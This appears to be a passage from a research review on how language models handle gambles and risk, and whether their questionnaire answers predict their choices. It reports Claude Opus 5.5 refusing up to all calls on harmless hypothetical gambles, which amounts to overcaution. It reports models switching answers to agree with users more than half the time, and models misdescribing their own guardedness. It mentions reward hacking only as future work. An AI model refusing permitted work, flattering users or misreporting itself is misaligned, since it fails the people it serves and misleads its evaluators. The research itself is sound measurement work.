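| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the largest stakes, Sonnet 5 was indifferent between a sure $7.6 million and a gamble worth $10 million on average. If *r* in the utility function *x*^(1−*r*) were fixed, the risk premium would be the same percentage at all stakes, but Sonnet 5's premiums imply an *r* of about 0.75 at $10 and 1.9 at $10 million.

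The four models in the upper rows became more cautious over large imaginary prizes, whereas Holt and Laury's human subjects did so only when the prizes were real. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but don't test them. The models may be reproducing how people treat large sums of real money, since their training data describes this at length. Or safety training may have made them more careful when a decision appears to matter, which would fit what Ouyang and colleagues found with Mistral.

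The neutral results for the two smaller models may depend on the prompt, which included the gamble's expected value. In a separate set of plain dollar gambles, Llama 4 Maverick was much more cautious. Its choices imply a premium of roughly 14% to 19% for a gamble worth $200 on average with the same relative spread. Qwen3-8B gave no usable results in that set because it took every sure amount offered, however small, when one outcome of the gamble was $0.

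### Who receives the payoff, and what it buys

Mikaelson and colleagues next varied who would receive the tokens. Nine models played the 20-token gamble for themselves, for a person and for another AI. In the last two cases, the prompt asked the model to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five models distinguished between recipients, and the table shows their certainty equivalents in tokens.

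| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person. This partly reflects a prediction that people tend to be risk-averse, so it doesn't show that the models themselves dislike risk more when a person is involved. The other four models (Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B) stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 for every recipient. If people really are risk-averse, this consistency is a weakness, because the four models don't account for that risk aversion.

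The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more processor cores or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a human recipient, each token was worth $10. The researchers compared each result with the same model's choices for the same recipient when the tokens bought nothing. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a statistically reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences.

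Most of the shifts were small. Only two were larger than one token, the gap between neighbouring sure amounts, and both occurred when Opus 5's choices would affect steering. The models had no reason to think anyone would deliver the cores, the steering or the money, and the researchers did not try to convince them. The choices were therefore still hypothetical, and the results show how models respond to a description of consequences.

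### Realistic scenarios

Setting the gambles in stories produced the largest shifts. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen stories, six about human affairs such as medicine, farming and transport, and seven in which the model manages its own resources or standing. Each story still offered a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble with equal chances of a better or a worse one. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most stories, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, with a certainty equivalent more than 20% below the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in a story about investing a pension fund.

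The story about its own autonomy changed Opus 5's choices the most. In one reply, it chose a framework that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a coin flip between 80 and 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake and that it distrusted a framework that might contain errors. Neither reason is a dislike of uncertainty. The certainty equivalent method assumes that more of the good is always better, so a model that doesn't favor more autonomy can look risk-averse whatever its attitude to risk.

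The pension story has a different problem. A fund manager chooses between a sure annual return and a fund that will return either 12% or 2% a year for ten years. The researchers use the average of the two rates, 7%, as the expected value. But over ten years $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, an average of about $2.16. A sure return would have to be about 8.0% a year to match that. A manager who maximises the average final sum should therefore choose the fund over a sure 7.5%, while one who maximises the average rate should not. Some models worked out the compounded sum.

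But this ambiguity can't explain the caution, because models also accepted sure returns of 5% or 5.5%. They usually justified this by pointing out that a decade of 2% returns could leave teachers' pensions short of money, and a human trustee might well reason the same way.

The researchers compared each model's choices in a story with its choices between plain gambles of similar size and spread, to separate the effect of the story from the effect of its numbers. By this test, nine of the thirteen stories made Opus 5 more cautious. Only the pension story clearly changed the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and no story changed those of Sonnet 5.

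### The most cautious model depends on the gamble

The table lists the most cautious model with usable results in each of four tests. It is not the same model every time, though it should be if gambles measured a stable trait.

| Gamble (even odds) | Expected value | Most cautious model | Its certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens or nothing, for itself | 10 tokens | Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 tokens |
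| 20 tokens or nothing, for a person | 10 tokens | Kimi K3 | 7.76 tokens |
| $400 or nothing, no story | $200 | GLM-5.2 | about $65 |
| $15 million or $5 million | $10 million | Claude Sonnet 5 | about $7.6 million |

GLM-5.2 gave up two-thirds of the expected value in the third gamble, but it was risk-neutral when it played for 20 tokens for itself. Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral in both token games. A company that used one of these tests to pick a cautious model could easily have picked a different model with another test.

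The models' risk attitudes were more consistent in direction than in size. Across the 21 token games and stories, no model was clearly risk-averse in some tasks and clearly risk-seeking in others. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that a certainty equivalent from a single list of choices is not a reliable profile of a model, and recommend pooling many tasks instead.

### When a model refuses to choose

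Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. It refused up to 100% of calls when choosing for itself, even if the tokens bought nothing, and 69% when choosing for a person with no money involved. It refused 70% of calls in the stories about AI and 33% in the stories about human affairs. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls on the same prompts. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis, but they still say it shows "more extreme risk aversion" than Opus 5.

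The refusals don't support that description, because a risk-averse model would take the sure amount and Opus 5.5 took neither option. The pattern also suggests that the model was reacting to wording. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused 33% of calls in one of the plain gambles, which had no story.

These refusals may have come from safety classifiers rather than the model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Opus 5.5 has such classifiers, which are separate filters that can decline a request. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for a related model, explains that a blocked request and a refusal by the model return the same basic code. Anthropic's documentation also describes an extra field that names the policy area behind a classifier's refusal, but Mikaelson and colleagues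 report that they received no reason.

Dropping the refusals and analysing only the remaining answers would not solve the problem. Suppose a model refuses 69% of calls at a given sure amount and takes the gamble in the rest. If it had answered every call, it might have taken the sure amount anywhere from 0% to 69% of the time. If the remaining answers had all been for the sure amount, the range would be 31% to 100%. Both ranges include 50%, so we can't tell from the data whether that amount is above or below the certainty equivalent. The same is true whenever a model refuses more than half the calls. At a refusal rate of 33%, we can tell only if at least about three-quarters of the remaining answers are for the same option.

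Researchers studying other attitudes have handled refusals more openly. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals from the main analysis but counts them for each model and condition. It then repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common one, to check whether the result changes. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classifies every reply before scoring any. In that study, eight models refused 8.6% of requests to state directly how much of one outcome they would trade for another, and they refused less often when the question took other forms. The refusal rate on one instrument is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which concerns bias tests, points out that filtering out refusals leaves a real behaviour unmeasured, and this omission matters for agents because declining to act can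 be the riskiest choice available.

### Do newer models simply calculate the expected value?

Models became more stable and more risk-neutral at the same time, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect a common cause. A model that calculates both expected values and picks the larger will be risk-neutral, and it will also be stable because the calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. If so, the stability comes from the method of answering rather than from a settled attitude to risk.

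Some evidence for this comes from the older OpenAI models, which were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together. Both conditions make the calculation easier.

The researchers also examined written reasoning from an older and a newer model in each of seven families. Two other language models classified 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, without knowing which model wrote them. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of such replies, and that value was rarely wrong. The older models could do the arithmetic, but they more often chose according to the story instead. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, it ignored the story completely in 35% of its replies, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6.

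These two findings are compatible if the role of calculation depends on whether a model can reason before answering. A model that must answer at once may be unable to do the calculation. Given room to reason, even the older models could do it, and the newer ones differed in how much weight they gave the result.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides independent support. It compared the choices of 20 models with a benchmark that always maximises expected value. The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated with this benchmark at 0.86 to 1, and the leading conversational models at below 0.5. Changing the order of the options or describing gains as losses also affected the conversational models' choices much more than the reasoning models'. Comparisons between pairs of open models with different training suggested that training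 in mathematical reasoning caused the difference. However, the study used only three pairs of gambles, and one result complicates that explanation, because conversational models that gave a one-sentence explanation were usually closer to the benchmark than those that gave a mathematical one. Ross and colleagues had also found that step-by-step reasoning did little to bring GPT-4's choices closer to expected value.

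Buchanan and Foster made twelve models answer with a single letter, which left them no room to calculate. All twelve were risk-averse. Their fitted formula implies that the least cautious model would accept a sure return of about 7% instead of a portfolio with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while the most cautious would accept a small certain loss. This fits the idea that models must calculate to be risk-neutral, but the subject may matter too, since even GPT-5.6 Sol was cautious when the questions were about investing.

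The explanation has other limits. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice. Opus 5 regularly calculates the expected value and then gives more weight to something else. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up 8% of the expected value at $10 million even though the prompt included the figure.

Models can also be consistent when they don't choose by expected value. When a bad outcome would trigger a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, models were cautious and rewording barely changed their answers. Cautious answers were much easier to shift when a bad outcome only meant less revenue or fewer trips. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that models answer consistently when the situation points to one clear rule, whatever that rule is.

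These results may not extend to agents. Every gamble in the benchmark had exact payoffs and even odds, so a model could compare the options with one line of arithmetic. An agent deciding whether to delete a folder without a backup has no such figures, and it may face a small chance of a very large loss, which the benchmark does not cover. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave to future research whether their profiles predict risky behavior such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

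## Do a model's questionnaire answers predict its choices in risk tasks?

Questionnaires have so far been poor predictors of how language models behave in risk tasks. When a model's settings vary, its scores for general personality traits are almost unrelated to how many cards it turns over in a card game. Answers to questions about the game itself predict play a little better, but the correlation is only about 0.1 when the model plays in a separate session, where it can't see its earlier answers. Questionnaires don't predict differences between models much better, although most of these comparisons concern caution in advice or conversation, where the model has nothing to win or lose.

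### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models and concluded that researchers can measure a chatbot's personality reliably and shape it with prompts. The questionnaires covered the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Risk attitude is not one of the five, but psychologists expect it to be related to some of them. For example, they expect neurotic people to take fewer risks.

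Two questionnaires can agree merely because both use rating scales, so the researchers also compared the scores with the models' behaviour in a writing task. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), the study's preprint, describes the 2,250 prompts they used to give the models different personalities. Under each prompt, a model answered the questionnaire and wrote social media status updates. The researchers used a program called Apply Magic Sauce to estimate personality from the updates, then correlated those estimates with the questionnaire scores.

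In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García said the method can test how well an evaluation predicts "behaviour in the real world". Status updates are a narrow sample of that behaviour. Writing one involves no gamble, so a model that writes like a daring person may still play a card game cautiously.

Another problem is that a prompt describing an outgoing person will probably lead a model both to report that it is outgoing and to write outgoing posts. The two scores then correlate because the model followed the same description twice. This correlation is useful to someone who wants a chatbot with a particular tone. But a developer checking how cautious a model is will often give it no such description, and needs to know whether its answers predict its behavior without one.

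### Broad traits and the card task

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their behavior on tasks that call for decisions. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. In separate sessions, each model did four tasks: the Columbia Card Task and tests of sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with the user), implicit social bias, and honesty about its own confidence. The researchers ran everything 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts (general instructions that precede a conversation) and three levels of randomness.

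They then used research on people to predict the direction of the association between each trait and each task. For example, more self-regulation should mean less risk-taking. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The answers may still contain some information, since chance alone would make only about one association in twenty significant at the usual 5% threshold. But because the relationship may run in either direction, nobody can use the answers to predict behaviour without measuring the behaviour too. Models also shouldn't be expected to match the human direction every time, because Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of just 0.06 between people's questionnaire answers and their behaviour in laboratory tasks.

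The larger models matched it more often, but only Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, was clearly above chance, at 82%.

Another reason to be careful with this result is that Han and colleagues compared each model with itself under different settings, and Big Five scores under such settings hardly repeat from one session to the next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), the correlation between sessions ranged from 0.01 for openness to 0.10 for neuroticism. Nearly all the variation within a model was therefore random, and random variation in one session can't predict behaviour in another. This leaves open whether a model with a higher average score takes more risks than other models.

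Han and colleagues also tried to create larger differences with personas. They used three styles of prompt to describe the model as having strong self-regulation, then tested whether its questionnaire answers and its card play predicted that the persona was in use. Each extra standard deviation of self-reported self-regulation multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by between 9 and 18, with the other traits held constant. For the number of cards turned, the multiplier was between 0.87 and 1.22, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. Similarly, an agreeable persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness, but its effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent.

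So a description can change what a model reports about itself without changing how it plays. But this description was about self-control, not risk, and a player with excellent self-control might turn few cards or many, depending on the rules and the player's goals.

### Asking about the game itself

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that broad traits were the wrong thing to ask about. In a separate study from the one on four small models described earlier, they used the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior (1991). According to this theory, people's behaviour follows from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel to do it (the subjective norm), and how far they feel able to do it (perceived behavioural control). Questions based on the theory name a specific act, setting and time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate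 with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

For the card task, the researchers wrote 13 items about following either a "loss-averse" or a "gain-seeking" strategy over the next 20 rounds, with one version for each strategy. The model rated its agreement with each item, including three about its intention, from 1 to 7. It then played 20 rounds, stating each time how many of 32 cards it would turn. Each round had one to three losing cards. A winning card was worth 10 to 20 points, and a losing card wiped out the round's gains and took away another 50 to 100 points.

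The researchers tested eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each model played under 27 combinations of system prompt, randomness setting and random seed, with each of the two versions of the questionnaire, giving 54 pairs of scores per model. The researchers correlated the questionnaire score for intending to follow a strategy with how closely the model's play matched that strategy.

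The average within-model correlation between questionnaire answers and choices in the game was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30) when both were in the same session, and 0.12 when they were in separate sessions. The difference is not statistically significant, since its confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26. The correlation was weak in both cases, though it may have been weaker when the model could no longer see its answers.

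The correlation also varied widely between models. In the same session, with the questionnaire answers still in view, it was 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.53 for Qwen3-235B and 0.50 for Mistral Large. The other eight models averaged about 0.03.

How well answers predict choices also depends on the question. Perceived behavioural control had a same-session correlation of only 0.14 with choices in the card task, although Kocielnik and colleagues had expected it to be the most relevant part of the theory for that task. In a related regression, its within-model effect fell from 0.21 in the same session to 0.03 in separate sessions. The figures of 0.22 and 0.12 come from the intention items, which predicted choices better.

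One analysis gives a more favourable result. For each setting, the researchers subtracted a model's intention to follow the loss-averse strategy from its intention to follow the gain-seeking one, which removes any general habit of agreeing with whatever the questionnaire proposes. The result had a correlation of 0.46 with the difference in cards turned. But this correlation pools all eleven models, so it mixes differences between models with differences within each one, and it comes from the same-session runs.

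Big Five scores predicted choices less well. In the same session, neuroticism had a correlation of 0.02 with card play, and openness had one of 0.06. Across all four tasks, only 3 of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than chance would usually produce. In separate sessions, however, the specific questions had only a small advantage. Intention had a correlation of 0.12 with card play, compared with 0.05 for neuroticism, the more predictive of the two traits in that setting.

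### Honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias

The other three tasks show that separating the sessions can make a large difference. The table gives the average within-model correlation between self-report and behaviour for each task. The last two columns show how consistent each measure was between the same-session and separate-session runs.

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
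|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card task (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the honesty task, the model answered 30 factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer, then rated it again after seeing the answer. The questionnaire asked about the strategies of keeping confidence in line with accuracy and keeping it stable. Most of the correlation remained in separate sessions, but mainly because of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven other models had correlations of 0.15 or below.

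In the sycophancy task, the model judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged each one again after the user suggested the opposite answer. The score was how often it switched. This score had a correlation of 0.47 with the model's questionnaire answers when both came from the same session, but the correlation disappeared when they came from separate sessions.

The negative correlation for implicit bias has a fairly simple explanation. The models sorted words into social groups in much the same stereotyped way whatever they had been asked in the questionnaire, and they tended to endorse unbiased sorting. A model that always sorts in a stereotyped way will score badly on the unbiased sorting it endorses and well on the fast, intuitive sorting it rejects. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest instead that trying to suppress bias may strengthen it, as some research on people has found. Their own comparison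 of matched runs gives that idea little support, because models did not sort in a more biased way in the runs where they expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased.

Kocielnik and colleagues report an average of 0.40 for the first three tasks in the same session, and note that this is within the human range for intentions and behaviour. The card task lowers this average and honesty raises it. The comparison is also loose, because the human figures come from comparisons between people, while the model figures come from comparing each model with itself.

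### How a questionnaire changes the behaviour that follows

The same-session correlation for sycophancy came from priming, in which earlier text influences a later response. A language model produces each reply from all the text in its current session, so a questionnaire about independent judgement and the model's answers to it become part of the prompt for the next task. Being asked about a strategy had much the same effect as a mild instruction to follow it, although the models were given no such instruction.

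The models switched to the user's answer in 55% of the dilemmas when there was no questionnaire in the session, 43% after questions about deferring when uncertain, and about 0% after questions about using independent judgement. A developer who asked a model about sycophancy and then tested it in the same conversation could conclude that the model was barely sycophantic, even though it might give way more than half the time in ordinary use.

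The card task shows priming as well. The table gives the average number of cards turned per round.

| Questionnaire earlier in the session | Cards turned |
|---|---|
| Loss-averse strategy | 8.1 |
| None | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 13.2 |
| Gain-seeking strategy | 18.9 |

A risk-neutral player makes a useful comparison. Suppose that there is one losing card, that each winning card adds 10 points, and that the penalty is 50. A player who turns *k* cards avoids the losing card with probability (32 − *k*)/32, so the expected payoff is:

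10*k* × (32 − *k*)/32 − 50 × *k*/32

A risk-neutral player does best by turning 13 or 14 cards when there is one losing card, about seven when there are two, and about four when there are three. If all the combinations of rules are equally common, that player turns about eight cards per round on average.

The models' usual average of 8.9 cards is therefore close to risk-neutral, though they could reach that average while adjusting poorly to the rules of each round. Questions about a loss-averse strategy barely changed the average, but questions about a gain-seeking strategy led the models to turn more than twice as many cards as would maximise their points. In a round with three losing cards, 10 points for each winning card and a 50-point penalty for hitting a losing card, turning 19 cards loses about 36 points on average, while turning four gains about nine.

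The Big Five result is more surprising, because that questionnaire has no questions about cards or gambling. Models that first answered its 44 questions, about being talkative, careless or easily worried, chose about four more cards per round. An evaluator therefore can't avoid priming just by choosing neutral questions. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend running the questionnaire and the risk task in separate sessions, which is also closer to how developers would use a questionnaire.

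### Could noise explain the weak result for cards?

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that self-reports predict behaviour when the behaviour is stable across sessions. This fits the sycophancy results, where neither the behaviour nor its correlation with self-reports carried over between sessions. It does not explain why the separate-session correlation was 0.53 for honesty but only 0.12 for the card task, since behaviour was about equally consistent in the two (0.45 and 0.41).

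Their self-reports differ more. The researchers describe self-reports as highly consistent in all four tasks, but the figure is only 0.23 for the card task, compared with 0.81 for honesty. The card-task items were also less consistent with one another than the items for the other tasks, and the researchers accept that noise may have weakened the result.

The correction for measurement error used earlier for people gives a rough idea of how much. If the two consistencies are treated as reliabilities, the corrected correlation for the card task is:

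0.12 / √(0.23 × 0.41) ≈ 0.39

The same calculation for honesty gives about 0.88. Given these figures, a model's stated intention could be moderately related to its card play, but one questionnaire and one game are too noisy to reveal the relationship.

The corrected correlation of 0.39 is a rough estimate and could be badly wrong. One of the two card games followed a questionnaire that changed how the models played, and the other did not, so the behavioural consistency of 0.41 reflects priming as well as noise. Both consistency figures are also averages over models that differ greatly, and the self-report figure may cover more than the intention items. Intention scores had a consistency of 0.53 across all four tasks, and using that figure instead lowers the corrected correlation to about 0.26.

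Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the 0.12 has a margin of about 0.08 either way, like the same-session figure, the corrected value could be from 0.13 to 0.65. Both consistencies are also far below 0.7, the minimum that Frey and colleagues adopted for such corrections. The calculation is a reason to repeat the questionnaire and the game more often, but it is not evidence that the true correlation is 0.39.

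### Personas make the answers steadier

Changing the random seed or the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, does not give the model a particular character. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 30 short persona descriptions in place of the 27 settings. The personas included a former Olympic discus thrower, a professional racing driver and a youth pastor who enjoys video games.

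The personas improved the self-reports. Consistency between sessions rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for intention scores across the four tasks, and from 0.01 to 0.61 for openness. Several models also gave more varied answers. But the correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate sessions barely changed for card play, from 0.12 to 0.10. It fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty and rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy. Models that lacked a positive correlation across sessions without personas still lacked one with them.

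This is evidence that noisy answers aren't the whole problem, because steadier answers should have raised the correlation. It is weaker evidence about personas that concern risk, because although a racing driver might seem bold, it isn't clear how many cards a discus thrower should turn over. Together with Han and colleagues' results, it suggests that a persona may give a model a distinct and stable questionnaire profile without changing its behaviour much. Both studies measured only answers and actions, so they can't show whether the two have separate sources inside a model. Experiments that steer the model's internal activations can test this more directly.

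### Comparing one model with another

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could still help a company choose between models, and results from the card task partly support this. In the same session, models with higher average neuroticism turned fewer cards. Risk-taking was 0.63 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of neuroticism, although differences in neuroticism within a model did not predict risk-taking. The between-model effect for the intention items was 0.24.

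With only 11 models, replacing a few could easily change either result. The neuroticism result was also one of eight comparisons between a trait and a task, and the only other significant result, between openness and implicit bias, was the opposite of what was expected.

The separate-session data are inconclusive. In the regression, the between-model effect of perceived behavioural control on card play was 0.00, but the scoring may have guaranteed that result. A model that turns few cards scores high for following the loss-averse strategy and low for following the gain-seeking one. If each model plays the same way in both cases, its two scores average to the same number as every other model's, so there are no differences between models to predict.

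Two studies with 25 models each give a better view of differences between models, though neither used a risk task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined the advice that models give. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires about impulsiveness and three other traits so that the statements were about advising people. They also turned each statement into scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions. Each model first rated its agreement with the statements, then answered each scenario 20 times in its own words.

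In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged it preferred to wait, but Grok 4, a model from xAI, told the user to book.

The researchers compared models' self-reports with their advice only on scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that models could not just follow an obvious social norm. Every model rated itself below 4 on the seven-point impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

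These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the middle of a rating scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. That rate also depends on the scenarios, which a language model wrote, and a more tempting set would have raised it for every model. Comparing how the models rank is a better test, but Taubenfeld and colleagues report that models' self-ratings often failed to predict their ranking in the advice they gave. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more of the corresponding advice, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

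The instructions required the models to recommend one action in no more than two sentences. Without this rule, most models tended to say both options were possible. The results therefore apply to cases where the user insists on a clear answer. The models were also advising on someone else's risk, and they may choose differently when acting for themselves.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether human personality questionnaires fail because they ask about the wrong traits. He wrote 300 items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which became five scales. The scale closest to a risk attitude is guardedness, which covers being cautious in general and refusing ambiguous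 requests.

The study measured behaviour by having each model reply five times to each of 20 ordinary user messages. Three language models rated all the replies on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
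| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well on how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports agreed little with either set of ratings. Verbosity was a partial exception, although its interval includes zero. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-reports agreed much better with the judge models than with people. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against other language models could therefore wrongly conclude that the responsiveness scale works.

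The result for guardedness is the most relevant to risk. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, and people rated it much less guarded than that.

Noise can't explain this mismatch, though it might explain the card-task result. The models' answers were very stable over repeated runs, and the human raters measured guardedness more reliably than any other quality. Correcting for the remaining error moves the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. With only 25 models, a weak positive relationship is still possible, but even at the upper end of the interval, 0.16, guardedness scores would be little help in identifying the more cautious model.

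## How much of the gap comes from the way the question is asked?

Part of the gap between what a model says and what it chooses comes from how the question is asked. When researchers let models answer "it depends" to general questions about their values, the other answers matched the models' choices in specific situations much better. But models also misdescribe their own priorities in tests that don't force a choice, so the answer format can't explain the whole gap. Most of this evidence concerns values, personality or medical decisions rather than risk attitudes. The "revealed preferences" in these studies are hypothetical choices, not actions the models took as agents.

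### General principles and specific cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions and 124 scenarios, including six questions and 39 scenarios about risk. The model had to pick one of two options each time. They put each general question in eleven wordings and counted how often the model favoured each principle, then did the same for the scenarios.

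Suppose a model favours principle A over principle B in 9 of 11 wordings but in only 5 of 10 scenarios. The share for A falls from 0.82 to 0.50, a difference of 0.32. Gu and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of shares:

0.5 × log₁₀(0.5/0.818) + 0.5 × log₁₀(0.5/0.182) ≈ 0.11

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical. It is very large when a model almost never endorsed a principle in general but follows it in scenarios. It would be infinite if the model never endorsed the principle but always followed it. To prevent this, the researchers add 0.001 to each general share, which limits the divergence to about 3, though a different constant would give a different limit.

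On the risk questions, GPT-4.1 had an average difference of 0.47 and an average divergence of 0.70, compared with 0.26 and 0.12 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's attitude to risk depends far more on context than Gemini's. But one of the six risk questions accounts for 60% of GPT-4.1's total divergence.

Some of the counted deviations are not contradictions. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then refused to swerve a car into two people to save five. Someone could consistently hold both views. In another example, after answering that language models should avoid gender stereotypes, a model must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he" and has no neutral option.

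One of the risk scenarios has the same problem. The model chooses between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and some versions add that most players recently chose the gamble. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option, so even a trivial detail could decide its answer.

### Forced choices between equal options

Suppose a risk-neutral model picks the first option whenever it has no preference. A researcher asks whether it prefers (A) a safe return or (B) a risky one with the same average, and it answers A. The researcher then offers it (A) a 50% chance of $100 or (B) $50 for certain, and it again answers A, this time choosing the gamble. The model appears to prefer safety when asked but take risks when choosing, although it was indifferent both times. If the second question had listed the sure amount first, the model would have looked consistently cautious, which is also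 wrong. Forced choices can therefore make stated attitudes seem to predict behavior when they don't, or hide a relationship that does exist.

Most tests mix ties like this with clear preferences. Suppose a model compares ten pairs of options, first in general terms and then in scenarios. It has a clear preference in six pairs and expresses it both times, but it has no preference in the other four and picks at random. On average, its answers will match by chance in two of those four, so the measured agreement is 80%. If the model can answer "equal" to the general questions, the researcher can drop the four ties, and agreement rises to 100%.

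Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) made this change with 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, two at a time. They also chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI system should lie to save a sick child. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, and ranked the values with Elo ratings, as used in chess. They calculated the rank correlation between the rankings from the two tasks. This is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

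In some versions, the model could also answer that the options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The rankings exclude these neutral answers.

| Where neutral answers were possible | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Neither part | Varied widely between models (about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B) |
| Value comparisons only | Much higher across models (about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B) |
| Value comparisons and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

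Mahajan and colleagues think the correlation rose in the second version because neutral answers filtered out weak preferences, as in the ten-pair example. The format also affected whether more capable models were more consistent. Across the 16 models with scores on a general capability index, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was −0.2 (not significant) when every choice was forced, and 0.58 when models could be neutral about values but not in dilemmas.

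In the third version, many models answered neutrally in most of the dilemmas, which left few decisions from which to rank their values. A model that was neutral 98% of the time, for example, would leave only 60 dilemmas for ranking 16 values. The collapse in this version therefore doesn't mean that models act against their stated values.

The second version is the most relevant of the three for predicting how agents act. An agent can sometimes stop and ask its user, but otherwise it has to do something, even if it would answer "it depends" in a questionnaire. The drawback of the higher correlation is that models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the value comparisons, and those answers don't predict what a model will do when it has to choose.

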